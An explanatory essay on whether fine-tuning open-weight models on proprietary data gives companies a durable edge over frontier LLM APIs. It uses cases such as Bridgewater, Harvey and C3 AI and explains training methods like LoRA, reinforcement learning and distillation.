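# Does a small model fine-tuned on proprietary data hold a durable advantage over frontier LLM APIs?

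## What is being compared, and what would make an advantage durable?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of writing, that produces text in response to text. Companies use these models to read contracts, answer customers, write software and sort documents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others run their strongest models on their own machines and rent them out through an API, a paid interface through which a customer's software sends text in and gets text back. A company can instead download a model whose developer has published its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds) and train it further on data that only the company holds. This further training is called fine-tuning. It takes more work at the start than renting, but its advocates expect it to produce an advantage that rivals cannot simply rent. The dispute is over how long that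 advantage lasts, given that suppliers release stronger models every few months.

### Sorting documents

Suppose an investment firm receives thousands of news articles, central-bank papers and emails a day and wants software to pick out the few worth an analyst's time. The quickest approach is a prompt, which is a set of written instructions sent with each document to a rented frontier model (one of the strongest general-purpose models available at the time). If the choice depends on facts the model lacks, such as what the firm currently owns, the firm can add retrieval, in which software finds relevant internal notes and adds them to the model's input. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting or retrieval, changes the model's parameters. The firm's analysts label documents as worth reading or not, and training adjusts an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) until its answers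 match their labels.

The hedge fund Bridgewater ran most of this comparison on six of its own tasks, such as judging whether an article matters to a senior investor and finding where the boilerplate in an email begins. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which Thinking Machines published in June 2026, reports the results. Given only a bare statement of the task, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with the fund's investors about half the time. With prompts that the investors wrote and revised, agreement rose to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% the investors wanted before relying on a system daily. An open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, scored 44.8% before fine-tuning and 84.7% after it, at about a fourteenth of the running cost per task. Both companies had reasons to favor this result. Bridgewater's investors defined the right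 answers, and the fund trained the model and graded the test, while Thinking Machines sells the training service the fund used. The comparison also left out retrieval.

Frontier models with retrieval alone passed 11% of C3 AI's own coding tests, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026). C3 AI is a business-software company whose internal programming framework does not appear in public training data. Agents and tools raised the pass rate to around 60%, but each answer then took about two minutes. Lorica takes this to mean that retrieval and fine-tuning solve different problems, which seems right. Retrieval can supply missing facts, but a model that weighs the facts differently from the firm's analysts needs something else, and the analysts often cannot write down how they weigh them.

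### Open, and small

A company's base model is the model it downloads and starts from. "Open" usually means less for these models than "open source" does for other software. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the formal open-source definition. This hardly matters for fine-tuning, because the weights are enough to continue training.

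"Small" causes more confusion. People in this debate apply it to models of about 3 billion parameters, which run on a laptop, and to models of a trillion, which need a server full of specialised chips. Bridgewater's model had 235 billion. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's summary of a Financial Times article, includes among its examples a legal version of the Chinese model Kimi 2.6, which has a trillion. The legal-software company Harvey then built its own model, Tenet, on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The word is useful only as a relative term, meaning smaller and cheaper to run than the frontier model being compared. API suppliers mostly don't disclose their models' sizes, so price is often the only evidence for that comparison.

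### Three rivals

A company can lead one competitor and trail another with the same model, so it matters whom the company has in mind.

The simplest competitor is a company that calls a frontier LLM API, paying the list price and getting each new release when everyone else does. To stay ahead of it, a fine-tuned model has to outperform the frontier model used with good prompts and retrieval.

A competitor may also fine-tune. It can download the same base model and rent the same training tools, and the research firm Forrester points out that any enterprise with the means to build such a model can do so. The resources required are considerable but well within a large company's budget. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson technical report* describes a family of models developed by no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, with at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips at any stage. Harvey trained Tenet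 on about 150 chips over two months and used no customer data. It used synthetic cases, public legal text and work by hired experts, and a rival with money could commission much the same material. Harvey also plans to offer law firms systems for building their own specialised models, in which case two competing firms might buy the same kind of advantage from it.

An API supplier can also compete with its customers. OpenAI hired Jason Boehmig, founder of the contract-management company Ironclad, to run its legal business, and Anthropic released a document-review plug-in for lawyers. *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives both moves as background to Harvey's decision to train a model. It attributes to Harvey co-founder Gabe Pereyra the view that such a company is more a future competitor than a supplier. Harvey was then buying 13 trillion tokens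 a month (tokens are the word fragments by which suppliers bill). OpenAI is also an investor in Harvey, and The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes Tenet as a replacement for OpenAI's models inside Harvey's product. A supplier can raise prices, release a better model, or sell directly to its customer's customers, but it does not have the customer's private records.

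### Barney's conditions

*Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, Jay Barney's 1991 paper, gives management scholars a standard way to assess whether an advantage will last. It assumes that firms hold different resources and that these differences persist, and it proposes checking whether a resource is valuable, whether it is rare, whether rivals can imitate it, and whether a substitute exists. Barney calls an advantage "sustained" only if it remains after rivals have stopped trying to duplicate it, however many years that takes. AI companies are still trying to duplicate each other's advantages, so a looser standard is more practical. A fine-tuned model's lead is durable if the company can keep it through several releases of the frontier models, and against a competitor who tries to copy it, at a cost the company is willing to keep paying.

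A fine-tuned model is valuable if it does a job that the company or its customers care about, and does it enough better or more cheaply to change what they do. At Bridgewater, the best rented model scored just below the 80% threshold at which investors would rely on it. The fine-tuned model scored six and a half points higher, which was enough to pass the threshold. The same lead would be worth very little on a task where the rented model was already good enough.

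A rival can get the same base model and training software, so any rarity must come from the data and the people who know how to use it. Neely (2026), in *Rent the frontier model, own the one trained on your work*, adds that most people with experience building training environments work in a handful of labs, which makes skill scarce too, at least for now.

Imitation is harder to judge, and Bridgewater's experience provides evidence both for and against a durable advantage. The fund first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not experts, and models trained on those labels did badly, which suggests that its investors' judgement was the scarce ingredient. But the investors did not have to label everything. The fund trained a first model on the vendors' labels and sent the investors only the examples where the model and the label disagreed. Another fund with good investors could follow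 this published method without Bridgewater's data.

The obvious substitute for proprietary labels is the next frontier model, which could become good enough at the task without them that they stop mattering. Thinking Machines found little sign of this. On the fund's tasks, GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. That comparison covers only two releases from one supplier, so it is weak evidence about the next three years.

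Later versions of the theory also require the firm to have an organisation able to absorb and apply its resources. For a fine-tuned model, that largely means being able to train again whenever a better base model appears. *The RBV*, a review of criticisms of this "resource-based view", includes the organisational requirement and calls for moving the theory into "a genuinely dynamic framework". That change matters a great deal for fine-tuned models because, although their rarity and value are easy to assess on a given day, the rented model and the base model both keep changing.

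### The arithmetic of a lead

A simple subtraction keeps track of those changes. Take three scores on the same test: the base model before fine-tuning, the same model after it, and the best rented model. The tuning gain is the rise from the first score to the fine-tuned one. The gap is the distance from the base model up to the best API. Then:

lead over the API = tuning gain − gap

The fine-tuned model's lead is its score minus the API's score. This equals the gain from fine-tuning the base model minus the gap between the API and the base model, since the base model's score cancels out. The split is useful because the company's data and training determine the gain, while the gap depends on the labs that release open-weight models and on the API suppliers, neither of which the company controls.

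In an invented case, a firm's base model sorts 60% of its documents correctly, the best API 75%, and the fine-tuned model 82%. The 22-point gain from fine-tuning closes the 15-point gap between the base model and the API and leaves a 7-point lead. The table shows the firm's figures after some later events, in percentage points.

| Event | Base | Best API | Fine-tuned | Gain | Gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
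| Launch | 60 | 75 | 82 | 22 | 15 | +7 |
| Supplier releases a better model | 60 | 80 | 82 | 22 | 20 | +2 |
| Supplier releases another | 60 | 84 | 82 | 22 | 24 | −2 |
| Firm retrains on a newer base; its data still teach a lot | 72 | 84 | 87 | 15 | 12 | +3 |
| Firm retrains on the same newer base; its data teach less | 72 | 84 | 82 | 10 | 12 | −2 |

In the two rows where the supplier moves, the firm loses its lead despite doing nothing wrong. In the last two rows the firm retrains, and the outcome depends on how much its data can still teach a stronger base model, which is the central question in the dispute. The new base starts 12 points higher, so the fine-tuned score rises only if the gain from fine-tuning shrinks by less than 12 points. That gain survives a change of base if the private data hold something that no general model learns by itself, but it disappears if they mostly taught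 the old base model things that newer ones already know.

A firm's lead over a competitor that also fine-tunes doesn't depend on how well the API performs. If both start from the same base model, the lead is the difference between their gains from fine-tuning.

Bridgewater's figures fit the formula, since a gain of 39.9 points minus a gap of 33.4 leaves a lead of 6.5. The gap looks large partly because the base model was old. Lambert dates the Qwen3 family to April 2025, more than a year before the fund published. Bridgewater also does not state which prompt it gave the untuned model, and prompts alone raised the rented models' scores by about 25 points. The choice of prompt affects the lead too. If Bridgewater had compared its model only with the average rented model on a bare prompt, it could have reported a lead of about 35 points.

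A large gain from fine-tuning does not guarantee a lead. Harvey reports that fine-tuning raised Tenet's rate of fully correct work by 9 points on its main legal benchmark and by 2 points on a companion set of contract tasks. Tenet came first on the contract tasks but second on the main benchmark, because it had started much further behind there.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and rented models in days, counting from when a rented model first reached the open model's current score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. That put Kimi 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The lag grows daily until the next open release shortens it, much as in the table. The gap on one company's documents may be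 wider or narrower than on these general tests.

### Four positions

People who expect private data to create a lasting lead are relying on the gain from training on it. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own edition of the write-up, says the model learned from its investors' labels and "not merely public financial text". CMS says models tuned for a whole profession tend to fall behind, but the advantage of tuning to a single firm's judgement may last because frontier models cannot access that judgement. Neely, following the investor Matt Turck, thinks the private data need not be an archive. AI agents leave a record of every task they attempt in a business, and a model trained on those records should improve with use.

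The opposing view is that general models overtake specialised ones, and the usual example is Harvey. Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat* reports that by mid-2025 general reasoning models were beating Harvey's earlier fine-tuned legal model on Harvey's own benchmark. The account is brief and secondhand, so it is limited evidence. Harvey also went back to fine-tuning about a year later, so its history doesn't settle the question.

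Others see the advantage as lower cost. Lorica (2026) argues in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* that open models only need to be good enough for the job, and that a better rented model matters less once they are. On this view, a lead of −2 is acceptable if the bill falls by 90%. However, a competitor can download the same cheap model, so low running costs are an advantage only over companies that still pay API prices.

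The last position is that the lasting advantage, or moat, comes from distribution and workflow. According to Sacra, Harvey's moat has moved from the model to the system around it, which chooses a model for each step, fetches the right documents, checks citations and fits the way lawyers already draft and review. Harvey can then swap one model for another. If Sacra is right, few law firms would leave even if a fine-tuned model fell two points behind the best API on benchmarks. Benchmark scores cannot test this, because it is a claim about how law firms buy software.

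## How does training on private data change a model?

The tuning gain is the part of a lead that a company creates itself, by changing the model's parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with a target, adjusts the parameters to make the target slightly more likely, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training methods differ mainly in where the target comes from, which determines what private data a company needs and what the model can learn from it.

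### Continued pretraining

The developer of a base model trains it to predict the next token across a huge amount of mostly public text. Continued pretraining is more of the same, on the company's own documents. Suppose an investment firm has twenty years of research memos. Nobody has to label them. The memos pass through the model in chunks, and the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) for each chunk is

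loss = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a memo mentions "covenant risk" and the model gave "covenant" a probability of 0.02, that word adds 3.9 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.7.

Training on private data mostly changes a model's knowledge of the firm's vocabulary, the names the firm deals with, and which subjects go together. The method needs a lot of text. For example, Cisco continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on billions of tokens about cybersecurity, according to Lorica.

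A model that predicts a document well may still answer questions about it badly. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 10,000 four-way multiple-choice questions about events of 2024 and tested three 7-billion-parameter models whose training data ended earlier. Guessing would score 25%. The models scored 28% to 33% before further training, and continued pretraining on Wikipedia's accounts of the events raised their scores to only 32% to 39%.

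### Supervised fine-tuning

Here the company supplies pairs: an input x and the output y that it wants. Bridgewater's labelled documents were of this kind. The loss for a pair is

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and training adds this up over all the pairs. It is the same formula as before except that only the answer's tokens count. If analysts marked an article "read" and the model gave that label a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. A few thousand such pairs can teach a format, a tone or a way of sorting. They can also carry the analysts' unwritten judgement, because the examples contain the results of it.

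New facts are harder to teach through fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked Google's PaLM 2-S simple factual questions and marked a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them it gave more wrong answers to other questions. After training on unknown facts alone, it answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly if training stopped at the best point, and 25.8% if training continued until it had learned every example. With a natural mixture of known and unknown facts, the figures were 43.5% and 41.8%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows.

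Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since supervised fine-tuning gave them their best scores on the 2024 events, 81% to 88%. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote their training questions from the same passages that GPT-4 used to write the test questions, so the tuned models had already practised on the events in the test. Gekhman and colleagues tested on facts that were not in the training set. Yang's tuned models may also have learned patterns in how AI systems write wrong answer options. A company can probably teach a model facts by training it on questions about each one, but it will have to do so again whenever the facts change.

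### Reinforcement learning with a grader

An expert can often tell a good answer from a bad one but has no time to write thousands of good ones. Reinforcement learning needs only the tasks and a way to score attempts, such as software tests for code or a checklist that another model applies.

The model writes several answers to one task and the grader scores each. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, subtracts the group's average from each score to get that answer's weight. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the weights are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The update makes the first answer's tokens more likely and those of the last two less likely, in proportion to the weights.

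In reinforcement learning, each score gives the model little information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates about one bit per attempt. At that rate, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 maths problems yield about 320,000 bits, roughly a thousand times less per token than supervised examples supply. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to add facts, though it works well for shaping behaviour. Expert judgement enters the training through the grader, which may be the most valuable private data a company with good experts has.

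When answers can't be checked mechanically, the usual method is to grade them against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on rubrics beat training on a single overall rating in medical and scientific tests. A smaller trial in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven expert criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some factual criteria stayed unmet, as one would expect from a method that gives the model so little information.

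C3 AI has had larger gains. In *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026) describe how the company collected questions that its own coding model kept answering badly and wrote a rubric covering structure, syntax and correct use of its software. Another model used the rubric to score the answers. On questions held back from training, the score rose from 65% to 83%. Scores on a separate coding test rose by 6 to 8 points, although the training included no such tasks. The team found it harder to define "correct" than to choose the algorithm, because vague criteria gave inconsistent scores that the model could not learn from.

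### On-policy distillation

Supervised examples give feedback on every token, but on somebody else's text. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own text but gives it one score at the end. On-policy distillation puts the useful halves together, with the help of a second model as teacher. The model in training, the student, writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose. The loss, known as reverse KL divergence, is

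loss = average of [log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)]

taken over the student's own tokens. Where the two agree, a token adds nothing. Where the student gave 0.8 and the teacher 0.1, it adds 2.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) includes a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A 4-billion-parameter student model treats it as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gives its largest penalties to the words that begin each wrong turn. It barely penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer follows from the preceding text. On-policy distillation also took less compute than reinforcement learning in the Qwen team's figures, which Thinking Machines Lab reproduces. Reinforcement learning took a model from 55.0% to 67.6% on a maths competition test in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached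 74.4% in 1,800.

To distill a model, the company needs only prompts and a teacher model whose token probabilities it can read, such as any open-weight model. Any knowledge or judgement the student gains has to be in the teacher already, so distillation creates no advantage by itself. It can compress a large tuned model into a cheaper one and repair damage done by other training.

### LoRA

All these methods can adjust every parameter in the model, but this takes far more hardware than running it, since the machines must hold the weights, the pending changes and the optimiser's running records. Many companies use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA*. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies the numbers passing through the model. LoRA freezes each matrix W and adds to it the product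 of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

Take a W of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072, under 0.8% of the original. A boils the 4,096 incoming numbers down to 16, and B turns those 16 into 4,096 corrections to W's output. B starts at zero, which means that the model starts out behaving exactly like the base. (Most implementations also multiply BA by a fixed constant.)

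Each training pass needs about two-thirds as much computation, and the saving in storage is much bigger. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the add-on to 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A hundred customised versions therefore need barely more space than one, and a supplier can keep one base model in memory with a separate add-on for each client.

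Rank-16 LoRA, which can change each weight matrix in only sixteen directions, is enough for some tasks and too limited for others. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full tuning on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of Python problems. The best LoRA version, at rank 256, solved 22.4%, about what full tuning had reached with a fifth of the text. When the training data was question-and-answer pairs about code, rank 256 matched full tuning (49.8% against 49.7%), while the more usual rank 16 reached only 35.8%.

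Thinking Machines Lab offers an explanation that fits these results. LoRA matches full tuning if the add-on has enough capacity for the information in the data and covers all the model's layers, including the large ones outside the attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another). Reinforcement learning provides so little information that even rank 1 is enough, while billions of tokens of raw text exceed the add-on's capacity. Yang and colleagues' poor result for continued pretraining is therefore weaker evidence against the method, because they used rank 16 and applied LoRA to only two of the attention matrices. Full tuning might have taught the models more about the 2024 events.

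An add-on is a correction to one particular W and is no use with another base model. When a better base model comes out, the company has to train again from its data, rubrics and tests, so it should keep those.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on a firm's memos changes parameters that it also uses for arithmetic, French and polite conversation. Training for one task can therefore make the model worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters's first, simple LoRA models got better at the target tasks and worse at others.

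Thinking Machines Lab measured the trade-off by training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the lab's internal documents. One test measured the model's knowledge of the documents, and the other checked whether it still followed instructions, such as using a required format.

| Training | Questions on internal documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Internal documents only | 43% | 45% |
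| 70% documents, 30% general chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

An internal assistant that ignores an additional four in ten instructions is hardly an improvement, even if it knows more about the company. Mixing in general chat data restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions but erased some of the new knowledge, and no proportion of chat data restored the full 85%. In the last row, the original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents, and the student regained its ability to follow instructions without losing what it had learned.

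LoRA partly protects a model against forgetting. After Biderman and colleagues trained a model on coding examples, it averaged 41.4% on tests of common sense and school science with full tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. Part of that gap arose because the rank 64 model had learned less code, but at rank 256 LoRA matched full tuning on code and still forgot less. In mathematics the two methods had nearly the same results. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also reports less forgetting with LoRA for the same task performance, except when training took very large steps, where LoRA forgot more than full tuning. On Thinking Machines Lab's internal documents, LoRA learned less than full tuning and still forgot.

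The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar scores on a new task and found that reinforcement learning kept far more of the model's earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the base model's existing behavior because it can only reinforce answers the model itself produces. Supervised fine-tuning can move the model further from that behavior because its examples don't have to resemble the model's own answers.

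In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models lost old knowledge quickly and gained new knowledge slowly, and replaying data from the original training alongside the new facts helped only partly. A company that tries such a remedy therefore also needs to test abilities it did not train, both at intervals during training and at the end. The harm that Gekhman and colleagues found from training on unknown facts appears late, so a company that monitors training can stop before then. Losing an unrelated ability, such as French, matters little for a model that only labels articles "read" or "skip", but it would be a problem for a general assistant for lawyers.

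### Adding the data earlier

Companies nearly always add private data last, by fine-tuning a model that someone else has already trained. In March 2026 researchers at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for model developers, argued that this is often a mistake, which they called the finetuner's fallacy. They trained models of 1 billion parameters from scratch on 200 billion tokens. Some got only general web text. For others, between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens came from a specialised collection of about 300 million tokens (symbolic music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs). At 5%, each passage was repeated about 33 times. The researchers then fine-tuned every model in the ordinary way on the same specialised collection, stopping when each performed best, so the models differed only in whether they had already been trained on that data.

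Early exposure cut the final loss on unseen specialised text by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. For scale, a 3-billion-parameter model without early exposure did better than a 1-billion-parameter model without it. Early exposure closed 81% of that gap for music and 23% for chemistry, and for proofs it put the smaller model ahead of the larger. It also raised scores on a maths test by up to 6 percentage points. Models with early exposure also forgot less during fine-tuning, because they had less left to learn. Replaying general data during fine-tuning, the standard remedy, slowed the overfitting but did not make up the difference.

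The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and gets worse on new ones. In fine-tuning, overfitting began after about five passes through the data. When specialised text is spread thinly through general text, the model can see it dozens of times without harm. With only 3 million or 30 million specialised tokens, however, early mixing helped little in long training runs and could hurt. Mixing in the 30-million-token set over only the last tenth of pretraining worked better.

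An earlier experiment on company filings had more favorable results from adding data last. Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, continued the pretraining of two finished Llama models, of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on 400 million tokens from ten years of American annual reports, quarterly reports and proxy statements. Each run took under ten hours on a single chip. The loss on unseen filings fell steadily, with most of the improvement in the first 200 million tokens. The loss on Wikipedia text barely moved, with no sign of forgetting.

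I see no contradiction between the two.

Ponnock's models trained on each filing once, in small training steps. The filings are ordinary English prose on a public website, so the base models had probably seen plenty like them. DatologyAI's models trained repeatedly on music notation and proofs. Biderman and colleagues likewise saw the least forgetting with a set of maths pages that were mostly English sentences. A firm whose private data are memos and emails is closer to Ponnock's case, while one with its own notation or programming language is closer to DatologyAI's. However, Ponnock measured only loss, not whether the models could do anything new with the filings.

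Few companies can act on DatologyAI's advice. Pretraining is already over when a base model is released for download, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch starts out far less capable than the 27-billion-parameter open model that C3 uses. DatologyAI estimates that the smaller model recovers its extra training cost after about a trillion tokens of use. Harvey was buying about 13 trillion tokens a month, but for work that no model of this size could do. DatologyAI also sells help with pretraining data, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. As a middle course, a company can start from a developer's partly trained model. Amazon's Nova Forge service, which Lorica says Reddit used, supplies saved model states for customers to build on.

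### When to leave the weights alone

A company should normally try prompting and retrieval before it trains a model, as C3 did. C3 tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 97 real programming tasks. Each task is an empty function with a description of what the function should do, and software tests check whether the finished code works. With a single search of C3's documentation, the models solved 11% of the tasks, no measurable improvement over working without retrieval. The search found relevant pages, but the models could not turn them into working code. As agents, they solved at most 61% and took two minutes per task.

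Delgoshaie and colleagues report that C3's tuned model, Narwhal V11, passed 74% of tasks in under a second on a single GPU. C3 continued pretraining the model on its private code, then applied reinforcement learning. The speed result is convincing. The 13-point lead in accuracy is less certain, because it amounts to about 13 of 97 tasks, and chance alone could easily shift either score by four or five points. C3 also wrote the test, and it sells AI software.

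The post gives no score for the untuned base model, so the gain from tuning is unknown. It does report that each of five switches to a stronger base raised the specialised score with the recipe unchanged. That is encouraging for anyone hoping to keep a lead by retraining, but without the untuned scores it is impossible to tell whether each new base gained as much from C3's private code as the last one did. Continued pretraining alone levelled off at about 75%, even with a base that scored around 99% on a general test.

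Retrieval, by contrast, did very well on the questions about 2024 events. When Yang and colleagues used software to pick the four most relevant passages for each question, the small models' scores rose from 28% to 33% to between 65% and 75%, without any training. Answering a question about an event mostly requires finding the right paragraph, whereas writing code for an unfamiliar framework requires hundreds of conventions at once, and one search is unlikely to return them all.

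Retrieval is the better choice for facts that change, such as prices, holdings, staff lists or the current text of a regulation. Once someone corrects the document, the next answer uses the correction, whereas a fact in the weights stays there until the next training run. Retrieval is also better when a reader has to check the source. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge in the weights is expensive to update and difficult to trace to its source. The main weakness of retrieval is that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it faithfully. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this risk as moving the reliability problem from the model to the retriever.

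Many companies will want both training and retrieval. Thomson Reuters trains its model to use the company's own search and research systems, so the model learns how to look things up and the documents can keep changing.

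## On which tasks do fine-tuned models beat frontier APIs?

Fine-tuned models most often beat frontier APIs at tasks that involve reading a text and choosing a short answer from a predefined list. Bridgewater's document sorting is the best-documented business case, and researchers have found similar results with patents, terrorist attacks and security files. General models do better on exam questions and diagnosis, where the right answer does not depend on one organisation's habits.

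### Bridgewater's six tasks

Three of the fund's tasks are judgements of relevance. The model decides whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central-bank document signals where interest rates are going, or whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. In the other three, the model finds where boilerplate begins in a document, finds where it begins in an email, or decides whether a research note contains anything besides boilerplate and, if so, on which page the new analysis ends.

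Investors find all six tasks easy but struggle to explain how they do them. In an example from Thinking Machines, investors mark a *Financial Times* headline about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant, and another about shares falling after he threatened China with tariffs as relevant. Both headlines mix geopolitics and finance, so a rule based on topic would not separate them.

The experts' prompts raised the rented models from about 50% to the mid-70s, partly by changing the question. A small company's share listing is financial news, but it hardly interests an investor who bets on whole economies, so the experts replaced "relevant or not" with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. Software that rewrites prompts automatically brought no further improvement, so the best rented model stayed at 78.2%.

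To clean the vendors' labels, the fund's investors re-examined only those that a first model, trained on the same labels, failed to reproduce. Such a failure meant that either the case was hard or the label was wrong. This saves expert time but would miss mistakes that the vendors made consistently, because the first model would learn them and reproduce the wrong labels. The team used this procedure only on the training data and measured the final accuracy on separate documents.

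Standard reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised Qwen3-235B from 44.8% to 73.5%, still below the best rented model. Three changes to the training method produced the remaining gains. The team gave each training batch a single task and rotated through the six. It replaced the formula that turns scores into updates with CISPO, which caps how much any single token can count. It also added on-policy distillation, which penalized answers that strayed too far from what a teacher model would write. The teacher was an earlier copy of the model, which the team replaced whenever validation accuracy reached a new high.

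| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 73.5% |
| Full recipe | 84.7% |
| Full recipe, but with tasks mixed in each batch | 72.2% |
| Full recipe without CISPO | 74.6% |
| Full recipe without on-policy distillation | 72.4% |
| Full recipe with a teacher that never changes | 81.6% |

Leaving out any one of the three changes undoes nearly all the improvement over standard GRPO. That is odd, because the other two should keep some of the gain. Perhaps the changes only work together, or perhaps scores vary a lot between training runs. The write-up reports neither repeated runs nor the number of test documents. Either way, the investors' labels were not enough by themselves, since with the same labels and an ordinary training recipe, the fund would have got better answers from a frontier API.

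With the full recipe, the fine-tuned model was wrong 15.3% of the time on average across the six tasks, compared with 21.8% for the best frontier API model, which is 29.8% fewer mistakes. Each task also cost 13.8 times less to run. Newer API models were closing the gap slowly at the time, since GPT 5.4 barely improved on GPT 5.2.

### Sorting into other people's categories

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, tested a small model on document classification at Clarivate, a company that sells patent information. One dataset held 2,252 patents on networked storage, which Clarivate's experts had sorted into five categories. The other was a public set on vision technology, such as smart glasses and retinal implants, with fourteen categories that can overlap. They replaced the text output of Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, with a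 small classifier that gives a probability for each category. They used a single GPU to train that classifier and a LoRA add-on.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Clarivate's patents | Public patents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.860 | 0.785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, five examples in the prompt | 0.823 | 0.752 |
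| Claude Opus 4.6, no examples | 0.785 | 0.694 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, told to reason first | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.4, five examples | 0.807 | 0.652 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompted only (better of two prompts) | 0.21 | 0.24 |

On Clarivate's patents, the Llama trailed the frontier model by 61 points before fine-tuning and gained 65 from it, which put it just under 4 points ahead. That lead is about 15 of the 400 test patents, and chance alone could move either score by nearly 2 points. The training was also unreliable. One of four runs on Clarivate's patents and three of four on the public set failed to learn the task, and Yousefiramandi and Cooney left those runs out of their averages. Much older and smaller models did as well as the Llama. PatentBERT, with 346 million parameters, scored 0.854 on Clarivate's patents. For this kind of sorting, the labelled examples seem to matter far more than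 which model is trained on them.

Fine-tuned models won by wider margins at classifying terrorist attacks. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database describes more than 200,000 incidents, and its staff label each with one or more of nine types, such as bombing, kidnapping or hijacking. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compares models on 2,000 incidents from 2017 onwards, with the fine-tuned models trained on earlier incidents. An answer counted as correct only if the model got all nine types right. The best fine-tuned model, ConfliBERT, scored 79.7%, and two others scored 75.8% and 72.9%. ConfliBERT has 110 million parameters and was trained on text about armed conflict before fine-tuning. Among the API models, Gemini 3 Flash scored 65.9%, Claude Haiku 4.5 61.0% and DeepSeek V3.2 56.5%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are their suppliers' cheaper models.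 Meher gave all three API models a list of the nine types but no examples.

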